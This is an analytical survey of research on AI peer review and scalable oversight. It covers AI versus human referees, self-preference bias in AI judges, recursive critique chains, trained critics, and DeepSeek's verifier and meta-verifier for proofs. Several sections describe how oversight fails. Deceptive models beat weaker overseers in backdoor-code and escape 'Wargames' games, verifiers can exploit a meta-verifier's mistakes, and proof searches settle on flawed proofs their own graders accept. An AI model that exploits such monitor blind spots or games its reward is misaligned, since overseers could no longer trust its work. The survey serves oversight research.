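The best evidence on what AI adds to human referees comes from Kim and colleagues, who had a panel of scientists judge both human and AI reviews of the papers from *Nature* and related journals. Three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) reviewed the versions that the human referees had seen, and could make up to five criticisms per paper. Of their points, 26% were ones that no human referee had raised, and the scientists considered 82% of these correct. The AI reviews averaged about four points, so each contained roughly 0.9 correct criticisms that no human had made.

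The scientists gave the top rating for significance to 58% of the correct new criticisms, compared with 64% of the correct ones that a human reviewer had also made.

An AI reviewer repeated 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, while a second human repeated 26%. By this measure, an AI reviewer differs from the first referee about as much as another person would. AI reviewers resemble each other much more than human reviewers do. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviews of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviews. Part of that gap arises because the AI reviews were about half as long, and any two points are more likely to match when there are fewer to choose from. But the gap is large enough that an editor with several human reviews would probably gain more from a first AI review than from a second one.

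Human referees also raise different kinds of problems than AI reviewers do. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole, while AI systems wrote most of the comments on claims, experiments and mathematics. A conference that replaced its referees with AI might catch more wrong equations but also accept more papers that repeat earlier work.

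The scientists in the *Nature* study judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human referee on each paper. Most of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from not knowing the customs of a subfield, losing track of material in long papers, or treating small problems as serious. An editor who lacks the same specialist knowledge may not notice the first kind of mistake.

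### Models that prefer their own work

Models also tend to give better marks to work that resembles their own, which is a problem when one model checks another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. They then compared the marks with how similarly each judge and model answered multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

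Like kappa, their similarity measure corrected for chance agreement, which here meant the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. It counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounted for how confident each model was in each possible answer.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

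Shared mistakes could produce this bias even if a judge has no liking for its own style. A judge that believes a wrong answer will miss the error when another model gives that answer, and will raise a false alarm when a model gives the right one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, as a result, judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. A leading model might therefore be too generous when it checks a weaker model's review and too harsh when it checks a stronger model's.

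Goel and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which AI judges favoured their own output. If an editor asks a model to choose between its own review and a referee's, the model may therefore choose its own even when the referee found the more serious error.

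## Critiques of critiques by people and by AI models

An AI reviewer can raise fifty possible problems with one paper, and someone has to decide which are real. Recursive oversight relies on judging problems being easier than finding them. Wen and colleagues tested this assumption directly in 2025, first with people and then with AI models.

They use the example of a complex mathematical proof to explain why judging a critique might be easier than checking the work itself. Checking the proof from scratch is hard, but a critique has already picked out the key steps, so anyone judging the critique knows where to look. They compare this to a manager who weighs subordinates' assessments without going through all the details. They also cite research suggesting that people are better at comparing two things than at grading one alone, and every level of their chain of critiques involves a comparison.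 As the levels go up, they argue, attention moves from specific details to general principles of evaluation.

A critic's list of key steps helps the next reader if it includes the right ones, but it could draw attention away from a broken step that the critic overlooked.

### Two answers, two critiques and a judge

The chain starts when two people separately answer a question and explain their reasoning. Two critics each read the question and both answers, compare the answers, and give their own answer with reasons. At the second level, a judge reads the question, the answers and both critiques, then answers the question too. At the third level, another judge reads all of this and two second-level judgements.

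The instructions for participants include an example question from a Chinese reading test: which of four activities does not show the value of passing on traditional crafts? One person chose the use of farm tools. The other chose making pottery for medicine, because the text mentions only household pottery. Both critics sided with the second person. The second-level judgement in the example agreed with them and added that one critic's argument about farm tools was weak. The judge improved the reasoning, but one of the first two people had already found the right answer.

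Second-level judges in this experiment had everything the critics had, so they could ignore the critiques and solve the question themselves. Wen and colleagues scored people on whether their final answer was right and didn't count the errors they found or missed in the critiques. The experiment therefore tests whether people do better when they have critiques alongside the work, which is different from testing how well they audit a review. It doesn't show that a critique is easy to judge without the work.

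A longer chain also takes more work, and the extra work alone could improve accuracy, so the researchers compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same effort. A second-level judgement rests on five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the judgement itself. Three critiques of the same two answers also make five pieces, so the researchers compared the second-level judgement with the majority view of three critics, breaking ties at random.

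### What each level added when people did all the work

The 32 participants all had degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. Each of the five tests had 64 multiple-choice questions, with a 20-minute limit per question at each level. The researchers assigned people to levels at random, and everyone took part in all of them.

| Share of questions right | One answer | One critique | Second-level judgement | Majority of three critiques |
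|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

In every test, accuracy rises at each step across the first three columns. However, most of the second level's advantage disappears in the last column. The second-level judge gained between 0 and 4 percentage points over three critics voting, or at most three questions in 64. Across all five tests, it gained about five questions in 320.

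The first level did somewhat better by the same standard. A majority of three critiques beat a majority of five plain answers by an average of 2.9 points, and the second level added another 1.6, about half as much. So critiques helped beyond the effect of counting more opinions.

Wen and colleagues tried a third level in two of the tests. Accuracy rose from 60.9% at the second level to 67.2% in English reading, and from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics. The third level also beat both of the votes that took equal effort, by 2.6 to 5.5 points. The gains over the second level amount to four questions in English and two in mathematics, which could easily be luck. Even if the third-level judges in English got every question right that the second-level judges had, chance alone would produce a four-to-nil split, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

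People usually took less time at higher levels. In Chinese reading, the average fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 13.9 for a critique and 10.3 for a second-level judgement. In mathematics, it rose slightly, from 14.6 to 15.5 minutes. People also became more confident. Both trends fit the claim that the work gets easier, but someone who has just read two critiques that agree might also feel surer and finish sooner without checking anything.

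If AI models do the lower levels, it may be better to hold constant the time of the person at the top than the total effort. Models can write answers and critiques with little human effort, so that person's time is the scarce resource. The more useful comparison is then between a person who judges AI answers directly and one who spends the same time but also gets AI critiques of them.

### People at the top of an AI chain

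The researchers tested this with two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They chose harder questions in mathematics and English, on which the models did better than the participants. A model wrote the answers and the lower levels of critique, and a person made only the final judgement.

| Person's accuracy | Answering alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
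|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who judged critiques of critiques did worse than those who judged critiques in three of the four settings. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per setting, or 256 in all. On that basis, people who judged the AI answers directly got 159 right, those who judged critiques got 165, and those who judged critiques of critiques got 164. Nearly all of the improvement over answering alone came from seeing the AI's answers.

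In all four settings, people who judged the answers were more accurate than the model that wrote them, by 1.6 to 7 points. This is encouraging for human oversight, because the same people were usually worse than the model at answering. In Wen and colleagues' table, people did better than the AI output they were judging in ten of twelve comparisons, although the paper says they did so consistently. Both exceptions were at the higher levels.

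People's confidence did not closely match these gains. With the smaller model in mathematics, their average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 when they received critiques as well as answers, but they got only two more questions right.

The choice of questions also favoured the chain. The researchers removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because its answers would all have been alike. The questions it always got wrong are the closest thing in this experiment to a shared blind spot. Every answer in the chain would have been wrong, and the critiques probably would have been too. People might have caught some of those errors, but the experiment can't show how many.

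### When both answers are wrong

A judge who only chooses between the answers on offer will fail whenever both are wrong. If each answer has a chance *p* of being right and the errors are independent, the best such a judge can do is

highest possible accuracy = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

Extra levels of critique don't raise this limit, because every critique in the chain is about the same two answers. The limit is lower if some questions are hard for everyone.

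In the all-human mathematics test, about 66% of the first answers were right, so judges who only chose between two of them could be expected to get at most about 89% right, or 57 questions out of 64. The second-level judges got 58 right and the third-level judges got 60, so people probably found a few right answers that neither of the first two had given. The numbers are small, and by chance both first answers may have been wrong on fewer questions than expected. But the participants could see the question, and their instructions allowed them to reject both answers and argue for another.

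Wen and colleagues broke down the results for AI models by whether the two inputs were right. They used Qwen2.5 14B and Google's Gemma2 9B, both small models from 2024.

| Share of final answers that were right | Two right inputs | One right, one wrong | Two wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, critique | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen, second level | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen, third level | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |
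| Gemma, critique | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma, second level | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma, third level | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |

The last column comes closest to a conditional catch rate because it shows how often the model reached the right answer when everything it had to compare was wrong. Qwen almost never did, although on a question with four options, a judge who knew only that both answers were wrong could guess among the rest and be right at least a third of the time.

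Gemma's results show how a chain of critiques can look better while getting worse at catching what earlier reviewers missed. As a critic, Gemma rejected more than a third of the right answers that both inputs shared, but it also rejected 13.6% of the shared wrong answers. At higher levels it agreed with its inputs more often, so it kept more of both.

The instructions may have caused some of this. The AI critic was told to identify "which person's answer is correct", which implies that one of the two is correct. The people in the earlier experiment had instructions that allowed for two wrong answers. A model told that both answers could be wrong might do better, and so might a much stronger model. Still, asking a model to pick the better of two answers, as developers often do in training, gives it the same kind of instruction.

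Even choosing between a right and a wrong answer was close to a coin toss. Suppose a judge always keeps a shared right answer, never escapes a shared wrong one, and picks correctly with probability *b* when the two differ. Its accuracy is then *p*² + 2*bp*(1 − *p*), so

gain from one level = (2*b* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*)

On a set of mathematics problems that were difficult for Qwen, 31.7% of its first answers were right. With *b* at 0.555, the formula predicts that a critique will add 2.4 points. It added 2.9, raising accuracy to 34.6%, and two further levels of critique added only 1.3 more. On two other sets of questions, one on graduate-level science and one on common misconceptions, two further levels changed Qwen's accuracy by less than a point. Gemma lost 1.8 and 2.7 points on the same two sets. Most of the other models Wen and colleagues tried had trouble improving on their first answers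 at the critique levels.

For a model like Qwen, generating more first answers would help more than adding levels of critique. If each answer has a 31.7% chance of being right, two independent answers include at least one correct answer 53% of the time at best, and four do so 78% of the time. The judge would still have to recognise the correct answer. For the same reason, it makes sense to send a paper to another referee before asking anyone to compare the reports.

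### When the judge is weaker than the model it checks

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a chain of critiques helps one AI model train another. A model wrote answers and criticised its own work, and a critic model made the final choice. The researchers trained a reward model, which scores answers, on these choices and then used it to pick the best of several new answers to mathematics problems.

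Extra levels of self-criticism generally helped when the model being supervised was larger than the critic. This is the study's best evidence for recursion, since people overseeing very capable AI would be the weaker party. When the critic was the stronger of the two, it did better by judging the answers directly, possibly because the weaker model's critiques misled it. This suggests that a strong second reader should read the work before reading a weaker reviewer's report.

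But this experiment, too, provides little evidence about errors that everyone misses. The critic had to reply "A" or "B" and could not reject both. The researchers then divided the share of problems on which the reward model picked a right answer by the share that had at least one right answer available. Problems on which every answer was wrong don't lower that score, so a system could get full marks without solving any of them.

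Wen and colleagues acknowledge that current models may be poor at finding critical errors and that their method could create false confidence in oversight. They suggest training models specifically to write critiques, which OpenAI had already begun to do.

### Critics trained to find flaws

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read critiques from a model trained to write them. Larger models were also better at criticising their own summaries.

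In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to critique computer code. To give the model examples with known errors, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then wrote the comments they would have made if they had found them. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That figure measures only preference, but the model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

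The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. This second look caught what the first one missed, and the critic did it by reading the work. Most of these tasks did not involve code, so the critic's skill carried over somewhat to other tasks.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a person into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. When contractors worked with the critic, the pair caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. The person therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, while the critic did more to reduce the number of missed bugs.

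Newer models seem to benefit from critiques too. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from a weak model improved a stronger model's answers on reasoning and instruction-following tasks, and that poor critiques reduced the benefit. Good critiques could help even when they were written about a different answer from the one being revised. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general advice about the problem, or from the prompt to try again, rather than from the critic finding a specific mistake.

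*When does debate help a weak judge?* comes closer to testing a further level of critique. A strong model answered a question about code or logic, a copy of it criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Judges did just as well when they saw only the answer and the critic's opening speech as when the two copies went on to rebut each other. The experiments used newer models than the Qwen2.5 tests, including Qwen3.5-35B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but again most of the useful information came from the first critique.

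Some judges gained nothing from the debate. They either summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it or were already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones. Helping the first kind of judge would require getting it to test the criticism against the answer, and helping the second would require providing a better critic. Adding another level of critique does neither, although training a model specifically to check critiques, as DeepSeek has done for mathematical proofs, might help.

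### How many levels, and how large a gap

These studies all involve mostly honest mistakes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines models that try to deceive their overseer. It also uses a different kind of chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks the next. The chains in the earlier experiments were made of successive critiques of the same answers.

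The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* at a particular game and the model trying to beat it has rating *H*, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

Models of varying general ability played four games against each other. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its company's control. The researchers fitted lines showing how skill in each role rose with general ability, and used them to calculate how well a chain of overseers would perform.

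Whether a chain helps depends on which role is easier. Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If an overseer has an advantage of *a* points over an opponent of equal general ability, and the chain divides the gap into *n* equal steps, then

chance that every step succeeds = [1 ÷ (1 + 10^((400 ÷ *n* − *a*) ÷ 400))]^*n*

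| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |

Adding oversight steps makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Engels and colleagues prove that, in their model, a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage. When overseeing is easier than deceiving, a few steps help but too many do harm. A wider capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees can justify more steps.

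For the actual games, they estimated the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The rates for the other games are low for a safety measure and fall further as the gap widens.

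Backdoor Code is the game most like looking for a missed error. More capable models won more often as attackers, mainly because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. When a backdoor worked, a more capable attacker was no more likely to get it past the overseer. The backdoors were fairly simple and often obvious to people, so the game may not show how hard it is to find a well-hidden flaw in a large program.

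Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and estimated the success of a whole chain by multiplying the success rates as if the steps were independent. Correlated errors make a second reviewer less useful, but they can help a chain in which every check must succeed. With the same success rate at each step, correlated failures tend to fall in the same chains, so more chains have no failures. However, a model trained under one overseer might learn what similar overseers fail to notice, which would make later checks harder than those in the single games.

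## An AI that checks the checker: DeepSeekMath-V2

AI models usually write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check until someone translates it. So developers often use other AI models to grade these proofs, and need a way to check the grades. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a system that includes a model trained to check the grader (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). DeepSeek trained its models on experts' judgements of proofs and of reviews, while the critics in Wen and colleagues' experiments relied on instructions alone.

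### Full marks for an invented error

DeepSeek's grader, the *verifier*, reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound argument with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs on the same scale. In training, the verifier graded these proofs and, if it used the required format, earned

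score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward does not depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof has a fatal error in step 12, so the expert gave it 0. The verifier overlooks that error, wrongly faults step 3, and also gives 0. It earns the full reward, even though anyone who used its review to repair the proof would work on the wrong step.

Training on verdicts alone can also teach a model to judge style. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a judge this way, and its verdicts on proofs improved considerably. But on problems with a numerical answer, the solutions it approved were correct about as often as before (63% against 60%, within the noise). They suspect that the judge had mainly learned to spot signs of a poor proof, such as missing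 justifications. They also tested a trivial rule that rejected every proof about a triangle and accepted any other proof containing three dashes in a row, which OpenAI's stronger models tended to use as a divider. On proofs from the collection they used for training, this rule was right 65% of the time, more often than the language model GPT-4.1.

### What the meta-verifier rewards

DeepSeek's solution was a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's review. It gives the review 0 if none of the reported faults is real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, the review gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes something wrongly or gives a score that doesn't fit the faults. Experts rated a sample of reviews in this way to provide training data. The verifier's reward then became

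reward = score reward × meta-verifier's rating

For the proof with the fatal error in step 12, a meta-verifier that made no mistakes would produce these rewards.

| What the review reports | Score given | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fatal error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
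| Only a real but minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that the meta-verifier gives top marks to a review that misses every error. Its instructions say it need not solve the problem or strictly assess the proof, and should accept a review that reports no errors "even if there are obvious errors". It can see the proof, but its job is to check the review for false alarms. This review earns nothing only because an expert had already found the flaw and given the proof 0.

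After training with the combined reward, the average rating of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a separate set of proofs, while its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier's check seems to have made the verifier's criticisms more truthful. However, the meta-verifier also supplied the ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising them, so some of the increase could come from reviews that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes.

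The unchanged accuracy means the verifier got no better at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. It may have got better at locating flaws, if real criticisms replaced invented ones. But the ratings would also have risen if it had dropped the invented criticisms and kept only the real ones it was already making. A count of the known flaws it reported before and after would settle this, but Shao and colleagues don't give one.

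### Many fresh reviews of each proof

To look for missed errors, the system has the verifier review the same proof many times from scratch. As the proofs got harder, experts needed longer to score them, so DeepSeek used these repeated reviews to produce scores automatically.

1. The verifier reviews the proof *n* times.
2. For each review that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes *m* separate assessments. The review counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
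3. If at least *k* valid reviews gave the lowest score that any review gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault holds up in any review, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The meta-verifier is much more useful here than its effect on the verifier's accuracy suggests. If each review has a 2% chance of reporting a fault in a correct proof, the chance of at least one false alarm in 64 independent reviews is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. Rejecting every proof that received a complaint would therefore reject most correct proofs. If the meta-verifier can remove the false alarms, DeepSeek can run enough fresh reviews to catch flaws that one review would probably miss.

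For example, let *n* be 64 and *k* be 3, and suppose that the verifier finds a certain fatal flaw in one review out of ten. If the reviews are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.9^64 ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1%. The chance that at least three reviews find it is about 96%, so if the meta-verifier confirms their findings, the proof will nearly always get the 0 it deserves.

Now suppose the verifier can never detect the flaw, perhaps because it treats a false lemma as a well-known fact. All 64 reviews pass the proof, so the meta-verifier has no reported flaws to assess and the proof gets a score of 1, as it would with any number of reviews.

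The mistake could then affect later training. If the proof was wrongly scored 1, a verifier that found the flaw and gave it 0 would receive a reward of 1 − |0 − 1| = 0. In the last two rounds of training, automatic scores entirely replaced the experts' scores. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic scores "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figure.

### When a search looks for proofs that pass

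DeepSeek also trained a model to write proofs and review its own work. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-review made up the other 24%. A wrong proof could earn 0.24 if the self-review described its faults accurately, but nothing if the self-review rated it correct. If the verifier missed the flaw, however, a wrong proof rated correct earned the full reward of 1, so training could favour flaws that the verifier overlooks.

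In the final tests, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. This is risky because models often overlook their own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study of 14 open models in which the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

For each hard problem, the model started with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to improve the best proofs, and repeated this process until one proof passed all 64 reviews or it reached 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

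- At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the system fully solved five of six problems.
- At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it fully solved four of six and earned partial credit on another.
- On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it fully solved 11 of 12 and scored 118 points out of 120. The best human score was 90.

The proofs of the fully solved problems had all passed 64 reviews. For the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proof. So on competition problems, the repeated reviews predicted the experts' judgments well, although 20 fully solved problems are too few to rule out that the reviews occasionally miss an error.

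When the system searches for a proof that passes, the chance that some flawed proof gets through is higher than 0.1%. If the search produces 1,000 flawed proofs, each with a 0.12% chance of passing, about one will pass on average. The search can produce that many, since each round yields up to 512 revised proofs.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cognitive well" for a search that settles on a wrong proof that its own grader accepts. The paper cites tests of an earlier system in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and graded proofs. On 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, the system produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row, and most of those solutions were completely wrong.

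The failure was much rarer when Dang and colleagues ran that system once themselves. It accepted solutions to 15 problems, and a separate AI grader with a reference solution found only one of them wrong, though they note that this grader misses some errors. The wrong solution included an admission that the final step was unproved. The original grader still accepted this solution in 6 of 20 new checks, but in none after the admission was deleted. Dang and colleagues concluded that the admission had led the grader to check only whether the partial results were true, not whether they together formed a proof.

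### A meta-verifier that has the expert's notes

A meta-verifier can recognise that a review missed an error if it is given a list of the errors. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 university-level proofs written by AI, and mathematicians marked the first fatal error in each and any smaller errors before it. AI verifiers reviewed the proofs without seeing the mathematicians' notes. A meta-verifier then compared each review with the notes, and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

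One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. It shows that if a shortest curve exists, it must be a circle, but never shows that one exists. An expert marked this gap as fatal. The meta-verifier would give a review that praised the whole proof a score of 1 under DeepSeek's instructions, but 0 under those of Kong and colleagues.

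| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs, and even GPT-5.5 accepted over a quarter. The last column is lower because the models sometimes rejected a proof for the wrong reason, as in the example of step 3. A model could still get half marks for rejecting a proof without finding its fatal error, so the column does not show the share of fatal errors found.

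Kong and colleagues also used their meta-verifier to train a verifier. The verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when the reward covered only the verdict, and 72.1% when the reward also covered the reasons. DeepSeek did not see this improvement in finding flawed proofs. It makes sense that a meta-verifier would help more when it has information about which errors the verifier missed. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a few proofs at most.

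More training data raised the rejection rate further. Kong and colleagues then had the verifier check each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if all eight checks passed it. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. The seven extra checks therefore caught 8 of every 23 invalid proofs that a single check missed, a conditional catch rate of about 35%. If the checks had been independent and every flaw equally easy to find, the extra seven would have caught practically all of the missed proofs.

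### What more passes still miss

Repeated checks help most when a single complaint is enough to reject a proof. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding a flaw. At least one of nine independent checks will find it 96% of the time, but a majority will find it only 10% of the time. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested both rules on AI solutions to olympiad problems. Majority voting made almost no difference, while rejecting a proof after any complaint worked better as they ran more checks.

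The best results came from having a model check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it found an error. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

When a model checks research mathematics repeatedly, it can soon stop finding new errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later acknowledged. Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini together missed about 40% of the errors. They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which mathematicians acting as referees had found 24 errors. One run found 54% of these, and further runs caught almost none of the rest, so their conditional catch rate was close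 to zero.

Changing how the model read the proofs helped more than running it again. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then check each block separately. This method found 66% of the referees' errors in one run and 71% after several. One olympiad proof showed only that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but later used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The model caught the mistake when both statements were in the same block. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem has a similar fault.

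Missing steps are particularly hard to catch by repeated checking. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested AI models on chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws, with five separate attempts at each chain. The models caught every contradiction all five times, but noticed only 42% of the missing steps even once.

### Wrong proofs that AI graders accept

The Ramanujan Challenge, a set of research problems in number theory, drew 228 submissions in the summer of 2026, with 4,802 pages of proofs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares human verdicts with those of three AI models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna). Each model graded the proofs with and without AI-written summaries that listed possible problems.

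| Verdicts on written proofs | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a proof that people had not judged correct | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Stricter than the human verdict | 13.9% | 18.0% |
| Same as the human verdict | 66.2% | 63.3% |

The top row is a share of all verdicts, not just those on flawed proofs. The improvement is about nine verdicts out of 411. The lists of problems made the graders stricter but no more accurate overall. The lists helped more with the computer code that accompanied many proofs, where agreement with people rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. The human reviewers had read AI summaries, so their verdicts were not completely independent.

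A stricter grader can still be the right choice. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, Dang and colleagues compared a grader that had the reference solution with a deliberately picky one that did not. The picky grader passed 17% of the flawed solutions, compared with 32% for the other, but it failed 26% of the good ones, compared with 6%. In a system that can try again, rejecting a good proof only leads to another attempt, while accepting a bad one ends the search with a wrong answer.

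*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient rule for proofs in theoretical computer science, accepting a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 graders passed it. If each grader independently had a 30% chance of finding a flaw, the rule would catch it only 22% of the time. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is reassuring, but even if a quarter of accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time.

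All these error rates depend on human verdicts, which can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that human graders had marked as fully correct. They judged that the AI had found a critical error the graders missed in 27 of these cases. Another 15 complaints concerned minor errors, and only eight were baseless. For Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 complaints were baseless.
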